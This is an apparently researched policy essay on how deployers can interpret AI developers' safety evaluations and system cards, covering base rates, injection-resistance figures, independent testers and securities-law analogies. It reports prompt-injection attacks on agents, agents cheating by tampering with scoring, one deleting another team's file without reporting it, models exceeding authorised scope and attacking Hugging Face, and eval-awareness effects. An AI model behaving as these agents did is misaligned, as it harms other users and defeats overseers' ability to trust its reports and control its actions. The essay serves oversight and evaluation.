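Anthropic sums up a safety evaluation as asking whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input". The retailer's customers will supply other inputs, and a difference in the mix can be enough to change the failure rate. If r₁ and r₂ are the failure rates for two kinds of conversation, and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of the total, then:

overall failure rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

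Suppose an agent wrongly pays 1% of dishonest claims in English and 5% of those in Spanish. In a test with 95% English conversations, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5%, or 1.2%. If a retailer uses the same model but receives 60% of its claims in English and 40% in Spanish, its rate will be 2.6%, more than twice as high. The retailer can calculate this if the developer publishes the rate for each language, but not from the 1.2% alone.

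The mix of prompts can also make a test's failure rate higher than the rate in normal use. OpenAI warns that the prompts in its image test don't represent normal use, because it designed them to elicit images that break the rules. Most customers who ask for a picture of a sofa aren't trying to do that, so the retailer should expect far fewer than 1% of its customers' images to break the rules.

This sum works only if the separate rates carry over, and the retailer may change those too. Its system prompt might tell the agent to keep customers happy, which could make the agent more generous with refunds. If the agent can also pay out money, a mistaken promise becomes a loss. If the retailer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own old chats in which staff gave in to persistent customers, the agent may learn to give in as well. Sidhpurwala and colleagues liken the model to an engine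 and the finished system to the car. OpenAI limits the findings of its image test to the model and safeguard configurations it evaluated.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect the result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents at OpenAI respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the middle of long tasks. All six models did worse in evaluations than in similar situations in real use, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it thinks somebody is checking. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. But telling it the true purpose of the evaluation, or a false one, shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of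 what the evaluation was for.

If this holds for refund agents, a developer's published failure rate might be too high. But the retailer shouldn't assume this, because the result comes from one company's models and one family of tests, and a model that correctly infers a test's purpose might look safer than it is.

The retailer may be unable to find out for itself how well a developer's tests predict its own results. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) considers a similar problem for teams at companies like Spotify, which would like to judge changes to AI features from tests on fixed sample prompts and skip slow experiments on live users. He concludes that this can work, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and can stop being true. Noise makes the check harder still. In his example, the test explains 60% of the variation in live results,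 but a simple estimate puts the figure at 24%. Spotify can at least run experiments on a very large number of users. A retailer that sees a handful of improper refunds a month could watch for a year and still not know whether the developer's test helped predict them.

### Safeguards that the deployer may not get

A chatbot in the developer's own app comes with the developer's standing instructions and filters, and often tools such as web search. A deployer's software usually sends requests to the model through the developer interface, or API, and may get only some of these protections. A result that is accurate for the app may therefore not describe the retailer's agent.

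A dispute over election answers shows how hard it can be to tell whether a reported risk applies to a deployer's own system. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives the figures. In October, 13.9% of answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three. Anthropic responded that the researchers had partly used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those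 on the web and found them comparable.

Anthropic's reply might reassure a voter who uses the website, but it should worry a deployer. If missing safeguards caused the errors, the deployer's product may lack those safeguards too, unless the deployer has built its own. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards made little difference and the model itself gets these questions wrong.

Anthropic had published a more encouraging result from its own test, in which two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, searched the web in response to 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. These figures are precise, but they measure how often the models searched, not how often they were right, and they don't apply to an agent without a search tool. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for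 voting advice. Deployers write their own instructions, so they can't assume that their systems improved too.

Developers have made this argument before. A Meta spokesman quoted in Fortune (2024) called earlier findings on chatbots' answers about elections "meaningless" because the tests didn't exactly match what a person would normally experience with a chatbot. He added that companies building on Meta's model through the API should read its guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections.

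Sometimes a developer does make clear that deployers need to add protection. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends outside tools for detecting images of child sexual abuse, including ones from Google, Meta and YouTube. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI specifies that its invisible watermark covers images made through the API, but it doesn't specify whether API customers get all the filters that it used in the test.

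### A card that deployers can use

In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for detecting child sexual abuse images, free to organisations that it approves, along with a model card. The classifier estimates how likely it is that an image shows abuse, and the deployer decides how high the estimate has to be before the system flags the image. The card (OpenAI, 2026) covers intended uses, fitting the classifier into a larger child-safety system, tests by outside partners and known limitations. The subject has some relevance to the retailer because customers may send the agent photos of damaged furniture. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) warns that any organisation that accepts uploaded images will sooner or later have to deal with abusive ones.

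Buyers of such classifiers previously had little information for judging them. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press explained that some developers train them on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a guess at the person's age, a method that can miss images where the child's face isn't visible. ROOST calls OpenAI's card the first for a classifier of this kind.

The model card is useful to a deployer mostly because it discloses the classifier's weaknesses. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A deployer can respond by flagging images at a lower score and paying for more human review, though only OpenAI and the organisations that hold the training data can fix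 the cause. According to ROOST, the classifier is also weaker on the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video, so the operator of a site that accepts videos knows to use another tool as well.

ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch. Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, belongs to ROOST, so the praise deserves some caution. Still, a developer trying only to look good probably would not have published the 61.3% figure.

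OpenAI also gives results from real use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags, while at invideo AI, another early partner, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Bans and confirmed images are different measures, so these figures don't show that the classifier works better at fal. Even with the same classifier and the same way of judging flags, the share of correct flags would differ between two sites if abusive images were more common at one of them.

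An invented example shows how large this effect can be. The retailer puts a filter in front of its agent to flag messages that try to trick it. The filter detects 95% of such messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one message in a thousand is a trick. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are tricks, and the filter flags 95 of them. The other 99,900 are honest, and it flags 999 of those. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. In general, if b is the share of messages that are tricks (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

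share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The same filter gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Messages that are tricks | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

A developer that tests the filter on equal numbers of tricks and honest messages could truthfully report that 99% of its flags are right. A retailer that expected the same accuracy on its own traffic might let the filter block customers automatically, which would turn away more than ten honest customers for every dishonest one. ROOST praises OpenAI's card for explaining why the share of correct flags can differ so much between a test and real traffic.

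The retailer can use the detection and false alarm rates to plan. Having a person check 1,094 messages at half a minute each would take about nine hours. If that is too much, the retailer could flag only messages with higher scores. If this lowered detection to 85% and false alarms to 0.1%, the filter would miss ten more tricks but flag only about 185 messages, and 46% of those flags would be right. With a low refund limit, that is probably a good trade. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) have noticed people leaving a similar kind of model at its default cut-off of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Deployers can hardly choose a better cut-off if the developer publishes results for only one.

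The developer can't supply the base rate, because it doesn't know how many of the retailer's customers are dishonest. The retailer can estimate it roughly by checking the first few hundred flags. If about 9% are correct, roughly one message in a thousand is a trick, assuming the developer's two rates hold for the retailer's customers.

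## Comparability across developers and independent checks

The furniture retailer can adjust one developer's test result for its own customers, but it needs comparable disclosures to choose between developers. Two disclosures are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference in what they describe. If one card reports that fraudsters succeeded in 1% of attempts and another reports 4%, the figures are comparable only if the second model would be easier to trick in the same shop.

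Two cards can share every heading and still report tests of very different difficulty, so a uniform format doesn't guarantee comparability across developers. Consistency over time doesn't guarantee it either. OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) with that of its older GPT-5.6 Sol, which helps a deployer decide whether to upgrade, but not whether to switch to Google. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, also distinguishes comparability from consistency and uniformity in its conceptual framework. It treats using the same methods every year as a means to comparability, and warns that making unlike things look alike doesn't improve comparability.

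### Trading cards for AI models

In the Free Systems newsletter article *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) set out to fit the most useful parts of a model's documents onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take nearly 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The documents were hard to compare for reasons besides length. They varied in how much space they gave to safety rather than capabilities, and in whether they reported a handful of measured results or dozens. Developers often ran different tests, and even when two reported the same benchmark, they might have used different tools, a different subset of the tasks or a different amount of reasoning. Scores on several familiar benchmarks had also clustered near the maximum, where small differences mean little. A harder benchmark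 solves that problem, but its scores can't be compared directly with older models' results on the previous one.

Campsie and colleagues don't think a developer's own test is necessarily bad, because developers often write new tests when existing ones miss a risk. Comparability therefore sometimes conflicts with relevance. A developer that discovers a new way to trick refund agents should test for it immediately, even though no competitor will have a comparable figure for a while.

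A small card with matching boxes could make matters worse by hiding these differences. On real Pokémon cards, 60 hit points always mean the same thing because one company writes the rules. Each AI developer sets its own rules for testing, so two cards could show "97" in the same box for tests that have almost nothing in common.

### Planted instructions in three developers' models

The figures on resistance to planted instructions, such as hidden text in an email that the retailer's agent reads, come from several sources. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August figures, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a figure from October. For Anthropic, VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026), a firm that summarised the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives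 a later figure for coding. The entry for Google comes from an outside test by the security startup Gray Swan, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% of attacks succeeded | Average over OpenAI's own tests |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% robustness | OpenAI's own score |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | Graphical interface, no safeguards |
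| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% within 200 attempts | Graphical interface, safeguards on |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% in 200 attempts | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0.41% | Coding, attacker that adapts, 200 attempts per scenario |
| Google's newest Gemini models | Among the strongest | Gray Swan's test |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's attack success rates can't be compared fairly because they come from different tests. If 97.13% is the share of attacks that GPT-6 Sol resisted, then 2.87% succeeded, averaged over OpenAI's own environments. Anthropic's 0.41% for its newer models comes from coding, while its 17.8% for Opus 4.6 comes from an agent operating a screen. Compared with OpenAI's figure, the first makes Anthropic's newer models look seven times as resistant, and the second makes Opus 4.6 look six times as vulnerable. Results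 for Opus 4.6 alone range from 0% to 78.6%, so the choice of test can matter more than the choice of developer.

Developers also use different attackers in their tests. For direct attacks, in which the user openly tries to override the agent's instructions, OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of these attacks. An automated attacker that has practised on one developer's models may do much better or worse against another's, and readers can't tell from the percentage how GPT-Red compares with a dishonest customer. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's figures don't give the probability of a breach in a real product.

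People can also leave out a result's conditions when they repeat it. According to Faisal, attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in Gray Swan's test succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". That can't be literally true, since 94.3% of 15 is about 14.1. It probably means at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 94.3% of cases, which is much less alarming than a 94.3% success rate for each attempt. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November, people attacking the same model succeeded in 11.4% of attempts.

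### When the order reverses

Suppose Developer A reports that 2% of refund frauds succeed on a single attempt, and Developer B reports that 8% succeed within ten attempts. A seems four times as safe. But if attempts are independent, A's rate over ten is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

That is more than twice B's rate, so the order reverses. Converting B's figure to a single attempt instead gives about 0.8%, compared with A's 2%, so the conclusion is the same.

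Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Unless attackers get better with practice, A's rate over ten attempts could be anywhere from 2% (if the same cases fail every time) to 20% (if no case fails twice), a range that includes B's 8%. In the invented refund test described earlier, the rate rose from 2% on the first request to 7% within ten. The same pattern here would put A at 7%, slightly better than B. The two published figures don't show which model is better, but adding either A's measured rate over ten attempts or B's rate on the first would.

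This assumes that the tests match in every other way, including the attackers' skill, the mix of languages, the safeguards, and the agents' tools and instructions. If A counted only payments and B also counted promises to pay, B would look worse because its test was stricter. The tests would also need enough cases. With 50 conversations each, 2% and 8% are one failure and four failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

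Testers also have to decide how to score a model that declines to answer. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index and included the older model's answers in the score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Each method is defensible, but a reader who compares one firm's Fable 5 score with the other's might be comparing scores that treat refusals differently.

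Models with similar safety scores can still behave differently in ways that matter to a deployer. The security company Reco gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty reply 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus 4.8 usually explained what it had spotted and why it was refusing. If an honest customer's email set off the same defence, Opus 4.8 would explain the problem, while Fable 5 would probably leave the customer waiting.

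### A common form, a common test or an outside tester

A fixed reporting form would be the easiest remedy. Developers would keep their own tests but report the results in the same boxes, with rates for both one attempt and ten. The retailer could see at once that one developer had tested with filters off, and an empty box is harder to overlook than a missing paragraph in a 300-page card. But the tests could still differ in difficulty. A developer that used weak attacks could fill in every box truthfully and rank best, and the shared format would make the retailer more likely to believe the ranking. In 2020 the SEC declined to prescribe measures of risk, partly because of a related concern that investors might rely on them too much.

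Something close to a common form already exists for AI developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed how transparent companies are about their models, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest (aicatnews, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

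The index scores how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. IBM's first place is no evidence that its models would refuse more fraudulent refunds than other companies' models. A company that published very poor safety results could outscore one that had a very safe model but disclosed little about it. The index covered OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

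The average score fell to 40, from 58 in the 2024 edition, at least partly because the test became harder and the set of companies changed. Stanford CRFM made several indicators harder to satisfy, added new ones and scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. The industry may also have become more secretive, but the two averages are not directly comparable, and the retailer has the same problem with system cards.

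If all developers ran the same test, they would all use the same cases. Developers can also test a model before anyone else has access to it, so the card could include the result on the day of release. Anthropic did something like this in June 2026, when it reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Outsiders couldn't have tested Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

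However, each developer would still control the settings and decide whether to publish. It could try several configurations and accurately report only the one that did best, and the retailer would never learn about the others. A shared test also has to be given to every developer, which makes its questions more likely to end up in some model's training data. Agents can also find answers during the test. NIST describes cases in which agents solved a task using information they wouldn't have had in the real situation.

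The third possibility is for an outsider to run the same test on every model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, does this with 17 benchmarks and includes published reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

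| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are convincing, but the small ones are less so. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck. The gap between Google's two entries is also much larger than the gap between Google's best and Anthropic's best, so the retailer can't judge a model by its developer's name.

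Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The retailer could accept the first model if that one scenario had nothing to do with refunds, but the second might cheat anywhere. Gray Swan publishes data for each environment, which helps distinguish such cases.

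The ranking also depends on the risk. Google's newest models were among the strongest on planted instructions, and that benchmark probably matters more to the retailer because its agent will read emails from strangers. Results from different testers are still hard to combine. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule, and it regards its rates as lower limits because its automated monitor may miss some cases. So a lower rate from AISI than from Gray Swan would not mean that the model had improved.

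Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks. It could lose business by displeasing those customers, though that doesn't prove any bias.

Developers may also train their models to do well on the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them hard for a model to memorise, but a developer could still train on hundreds of similar scenarios. This can benefit users even if the developer only wanted a better ranking, for example if the model stops deleting other teams' files. It becomes a problem when the score improves more than the model's behaviour in real use.

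After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more overreach from Astra than from Sol in a similar test. Training aimed too narrowly at one kind of test could explain the discrepancy, but so could ordinary differences between the two tests. OpenAI later specified in the system card which alignment evaluations it had built after training. Every system card should include this detail, because a developer can't have trained a model on a test that didn't exist yet.

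An outside test is probably the best basis for a small deployer to rank models, because one tester has applied the same settings to all of them. It can't replace the developer's card, since outsiders don't see everything the developer knows and may not test the risk that matters to the deployer. If the tester replaced some scenarios every few months and kept the others, developers would find it harder to train to the test, and some comparison with older models would still be possible.

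### Who checks the claims

Comparable figures can still be false. A company's audit covers the financial statements and, at larger companies, the controls over financial reporting, though an investor might assume it covers the whole annual report. Under US auditing standard AS 2710, the auditor must read the rest of the report, including the risk factors, and consider whether anything materially conflicts with the financial statements, but doesn't have to verify it. For example, the auditor should object if the company's debt is $40 million in the risk factors and $400 million on the balance sheet, but would not have to check a statement in the risk factors that a backup factory could open within a week.

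SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years and can ask for clearer risk factors, but they work mostly from the filings themselves. Researchers found that the prices of shares and default insurance responded to risk factors, even though nobody independent had verified the text. A disclosure can evidently be informative without an audit, at least where false statements carry legal risks.

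Some outside reviews of AI safety claims go deeper than this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for its review. METR says it also used other non-public evidence from Anthropic, outside research and its own measurements of the model. It reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one.

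In its October 2026 review, METR assessed a later claim by Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

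A pass or fail verdict would have lost most of this, because METR accepted the conclusion but not the strength of the evidence. The review also shows why checkers need access to confidential material, since outside readers could not have learned that the withheld examples pointed the other way. A checker that can't publish such material can still disclose whether the material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

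Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the arrangement will produce meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

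One difficulty is that few people have the expertise to do independent checks, and developers want to hire them. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the transparency index's scores were final. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's report on verification, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. An evaluator who may later want a job at a company isn't fully independent of it, though none of this suggests that these people did dishonest work.

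That report, which Ziosi co-wrote, describes California's approach as "trust but verify". Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get powers to check their claims. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Illinois law is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, and an auditor who looks only at that may never see a refund test. Checking one would not be difficult, since the auditor would need to confirm that the developer ran the test as described, on the version that customers get, and hadn't left out worse results.

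An industry standards body could both make developers' disclosures comparable and check them independently. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation is funded by US brokers, writes rules for them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. A similar body for AI could run the same tests on every member's models under the same settings. The obvious danger is that the largest developers would pay for the tests and might help choose them. Elon Musk has suggested that competitors test each other's models instead, which would give the testers a strong reason to find faults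 but also a reason to exaggerate them.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to bring outside evaluators into their development process. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen wants common standards of measurement, a duty to fix the faults that testers find, and a way to notify the relevant outside parties when a model fails a check. Those parties should include small deployers, because a retailer that hears about a failed test can lower its refund limit the same day, while the developer may need weeks to fix the model.

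## Liability and the choice between vague and specific wording

In the invented refund test, 7% of simulated fraudsters got a refund within ten requests. The developer can leave this result out of the system card, publish it with the test conditions, or warn only that "agents may sometimes take actions that users did not intend". The furniture retailer would learn most from the published result, but the developer's lawyers will probably prefer the warning.

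A comparison of expected costs shows why:

expected legal cost = chance of a successful claim × cost of that claim

If the developer stays silent and deployers lose money to refund fraud, they can argue that it hid a danger it knew about. If it publishes 7% and the rate in real shops turns out to be 15%, they can argue that the figure was false. Nobody can prove the broad warning false, and it covers almost anything that might go wrong. Suppose a successful claim costs $10 million and the chances are as follows (all the figures are invented):

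| What the developer publishes | Chance of a successful claim | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | $300,000 |
| The 7% result | 1.5% | $150,000 |
| A broad warning | 0.2% | $20,000 |

Publishing the result costs the developer $130,000 more than the warning. If the result helped 1,000 small deployers set better refund limits and save $500 each, they would save $500,000 in total. Publication would then be worthwhile overall, but the developer would bear the extra cost and get none of the savings. To recover that cost, it would need at least $130,000 in extra profit from buyers who value the information, and small deployers have little power to reward the developer.

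The order of the costs matters more here than their size. A broad warning would stop being the cheapest choice if courts often punished vagueness, or if the law protected honest numbers. Securities law was supposed to impose something like that penalty on vagueness.

### The safe harbor of 1995

A safe harbor is a rule that protects speakers from liability if they meet stated conditions. Congress created one for companies' forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 because it feared that shareholder lawsuits were discouraging managers from talking about the future. The act protects a forecast if the company identifies it as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could cause the outcome to differ from the forecast. Even if the cautions are inadequate, shareholders must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

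Suppose a listed sofa maker forecasts 20% growth and warns that its largest customer, which accounts for 30% of sales, may not renew its contract in March. Sales grow by only 5%, the share price falls and shareholders sue. The judge first decides whether the growth figure was a forecast and then whether the warning was meaningful. If both are true, the judge will typically dismiss the claim about the forecast without examining what the managers believed. The company then avoids handing over years of internal emails, which is often the most expensive part of a lawsuit.

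Because of this protection, risk factors now help protect companies from liability for statements made elsewhere. According to *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014), courts let a company put its cautions in the annual report and refer to them in a later press release or call with investors. The company doesn't have to list every risk, or even the one that eventually makes its forecast wrong.

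Congress didn't define "meaningful", but its report on the act ruled out boilerplate. Courts have since rejected warnings that stayed the same while the risks changed and warnings too cryptic for an average investor to understand. In principle, the law favours text that is substantial, current and clear.

The safe harbor protects only statements about the future, which limits its value as a template for rules on system cards. "We expect the next version to resist fraud better" is a forecast, but "14 of 200 simulated customers obtained a refund" describes something that has already happened. If lawmakers copied the 1995 rule for AI developers, it would protect the forecast but not the test result, which is nearly the opposite of what the retailer needs.

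### What companies write when they expect lawsuits

From 1996 to 2004, most companies could choose whether to put risk factors in their annual reports. The safe harbor gave them a reason to do so, and that reason was much stronger for companies that were likely to be sued. Nelson and Pritchard used this difference to study how liability affects disclosure.

They estimated each company's chance of facing a shareholder class action and found that it was substantial only for the riskiest tenth. They then sampled 181 companies that had been in that tenth in at least one year and 112 that had never been close to it, and followed both groups until 2010. They measured each risk section's length, its overlap with the previous year's text, and its readability, using a formula based on sentence length and long words.

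While disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of lawsuits wrote longer, more readable risk factors than low-risk companies and changed more of the text each year. These differences remained after controls for company size, growth, auditor and the style of the rest of the report. The median high-risk company wrote 265 words of risk factors in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median for low-risk companies never passed 600 words before the SEC's requirement took effect in 2005.

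The requirement narrowed the gap. Low-risk companies suddenly wrote much longer sections, though these were still typically less than half as long as those of high-risk companies. The two groups no longer differed significantly in readability. They also did not differ significantly in how much text they repeated once Nelson and Pritchard left out 2005, when many low-risk companies were writing their first full section.

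Companies added text when their risk of being sued rose, but didn't remove text when the risk fell. Leaving an old warning in place has almost no downside, and deleting it might look foolish later. This helps explain why risk sections keep growing even though no single year's additions seem unreasonable.

Nelson and Pritchard also tested whether the amount of text predicted how risky a company's shares would be in the following year. Before the requirement, it did for high-risk companies but not for low-risk ones. Afterwards, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This may be partly because high-risk companies' sections became less informative, since the length of those sections still predicted share volatility but no longer predicted beta.

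The threat of lawsuits seems to have led companies to disclose more, and more carefully. But none of the three measures counts names, amounts or dates, so a company could score well on all of them with a long, freshly written and readable section that contained no specific facts.

### What judges and SEC staff accept

In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) studied how judges and regulators respond to companies' risk factor disclosures. The figures below come from the paper's 2018 manuscript.

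One study covers more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015 on whether to dismiss lawsuits over forecasts. In 409 of them, the judge ruled explicitly on the company's cautionary statements, finding them adequate in 264 and inadequate in 145. The judges' stated reasons mostly agree with the official guidance. Judges cited specific or tailored language 57 times in favour of companies, and vague or boilerplate language 35 times against companies.

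Other reasons judges gave favour vague wording. In 30 opinions judges counted the length of the cautions in the company's favour, and one was impressed that Motorola's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". In 13 opinions judges relied on the cautions' similarity to wording that an earlier court had approved, which gives lawyers a strong reason to copy that wording. The most common reason for ruling against a company, cited 51 times, was that it had left out a material risk, and a broad warning is less likely to leave something out than a narrow one.

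Cazier and colleagues then statistically analysed 144 of the lawsuits, all from after 2005. They measured length by word count and specificity much as Hope and colleagues had, comparing each company on both with the rival whose business description was most similar. An increase in length from the first quartile to the third lowered the probability of an "inadequate" ruling by 7.6%, and an equivalent drop in specificity lowered it by 13.7%. Standardised wording made no significant difference to the rulings.

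Wording did seem to matter to the SEC, whose staff send companies letters about problems in their filings. Across roughly 33,700 company-year observations, companies whose risk factors used more of their industry's common phrases were slightly less likely to get a letter about those risk factors. The difference between the first and third quartiles was only about 0.5%, and it appeared only for phrases common within the industry, not for phrases common to companies in general. That makes sense if staff who specialise in an industry notice filings that differ from others in that industry.

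In a random sample of 200 of these letters, staff most often asked for more specific information, doing so 84 times. They asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only seven times. So a company that receives a letter will probably have to be more specific, but it can reduce its chance of receiving one by using wording similar to other companies'.

These are correlations, and the court results are fragile because the sample is small. With the fullest set of controls, the evidence on length was weak, but the evidence on specificity remained strong. The court sample also includes only companies that shareholders sued. If specific warnings deter some lawsuits, the results would miss that benefit and overstate the legal risk of being specific.

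Encouragingly for anyone who wants numbers in a system card, Cazier and colleagues found that the court result came mainly from the names of people, places and organisations, and less from amounts, percentages and dates. Hope and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for investors, who seemed to respond to amounts and dates but not to names. The details that investors use may therefore not be the ones that cause the most trouble in court, although neither study set out to test this.

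The two studies of liability are compatible. Nelson and Pritchard show that companies fearing lawsuits write longer disclosures and revise them more often. Cazier and colleagues show that longer disclosures help a company once shareholders have sued, although specific detail seems to hurt it. A lawyer who had read both papers would advise a company worried about lawsuits to publish a long, up-to-date and readable list of broad warnings. If lawmakers only made AI developers easier to sue over their cards, they should expect longer cards, but not necessarily more test results.

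### When a broad warning fails

In June 2026, the law firm Katten reviewed several recent rulings and described three ways broad warnings can fail to protect a company from liability. However, a federal court observed in 2024 that successful fraud claims based on risk warnings are relatively uncommon.

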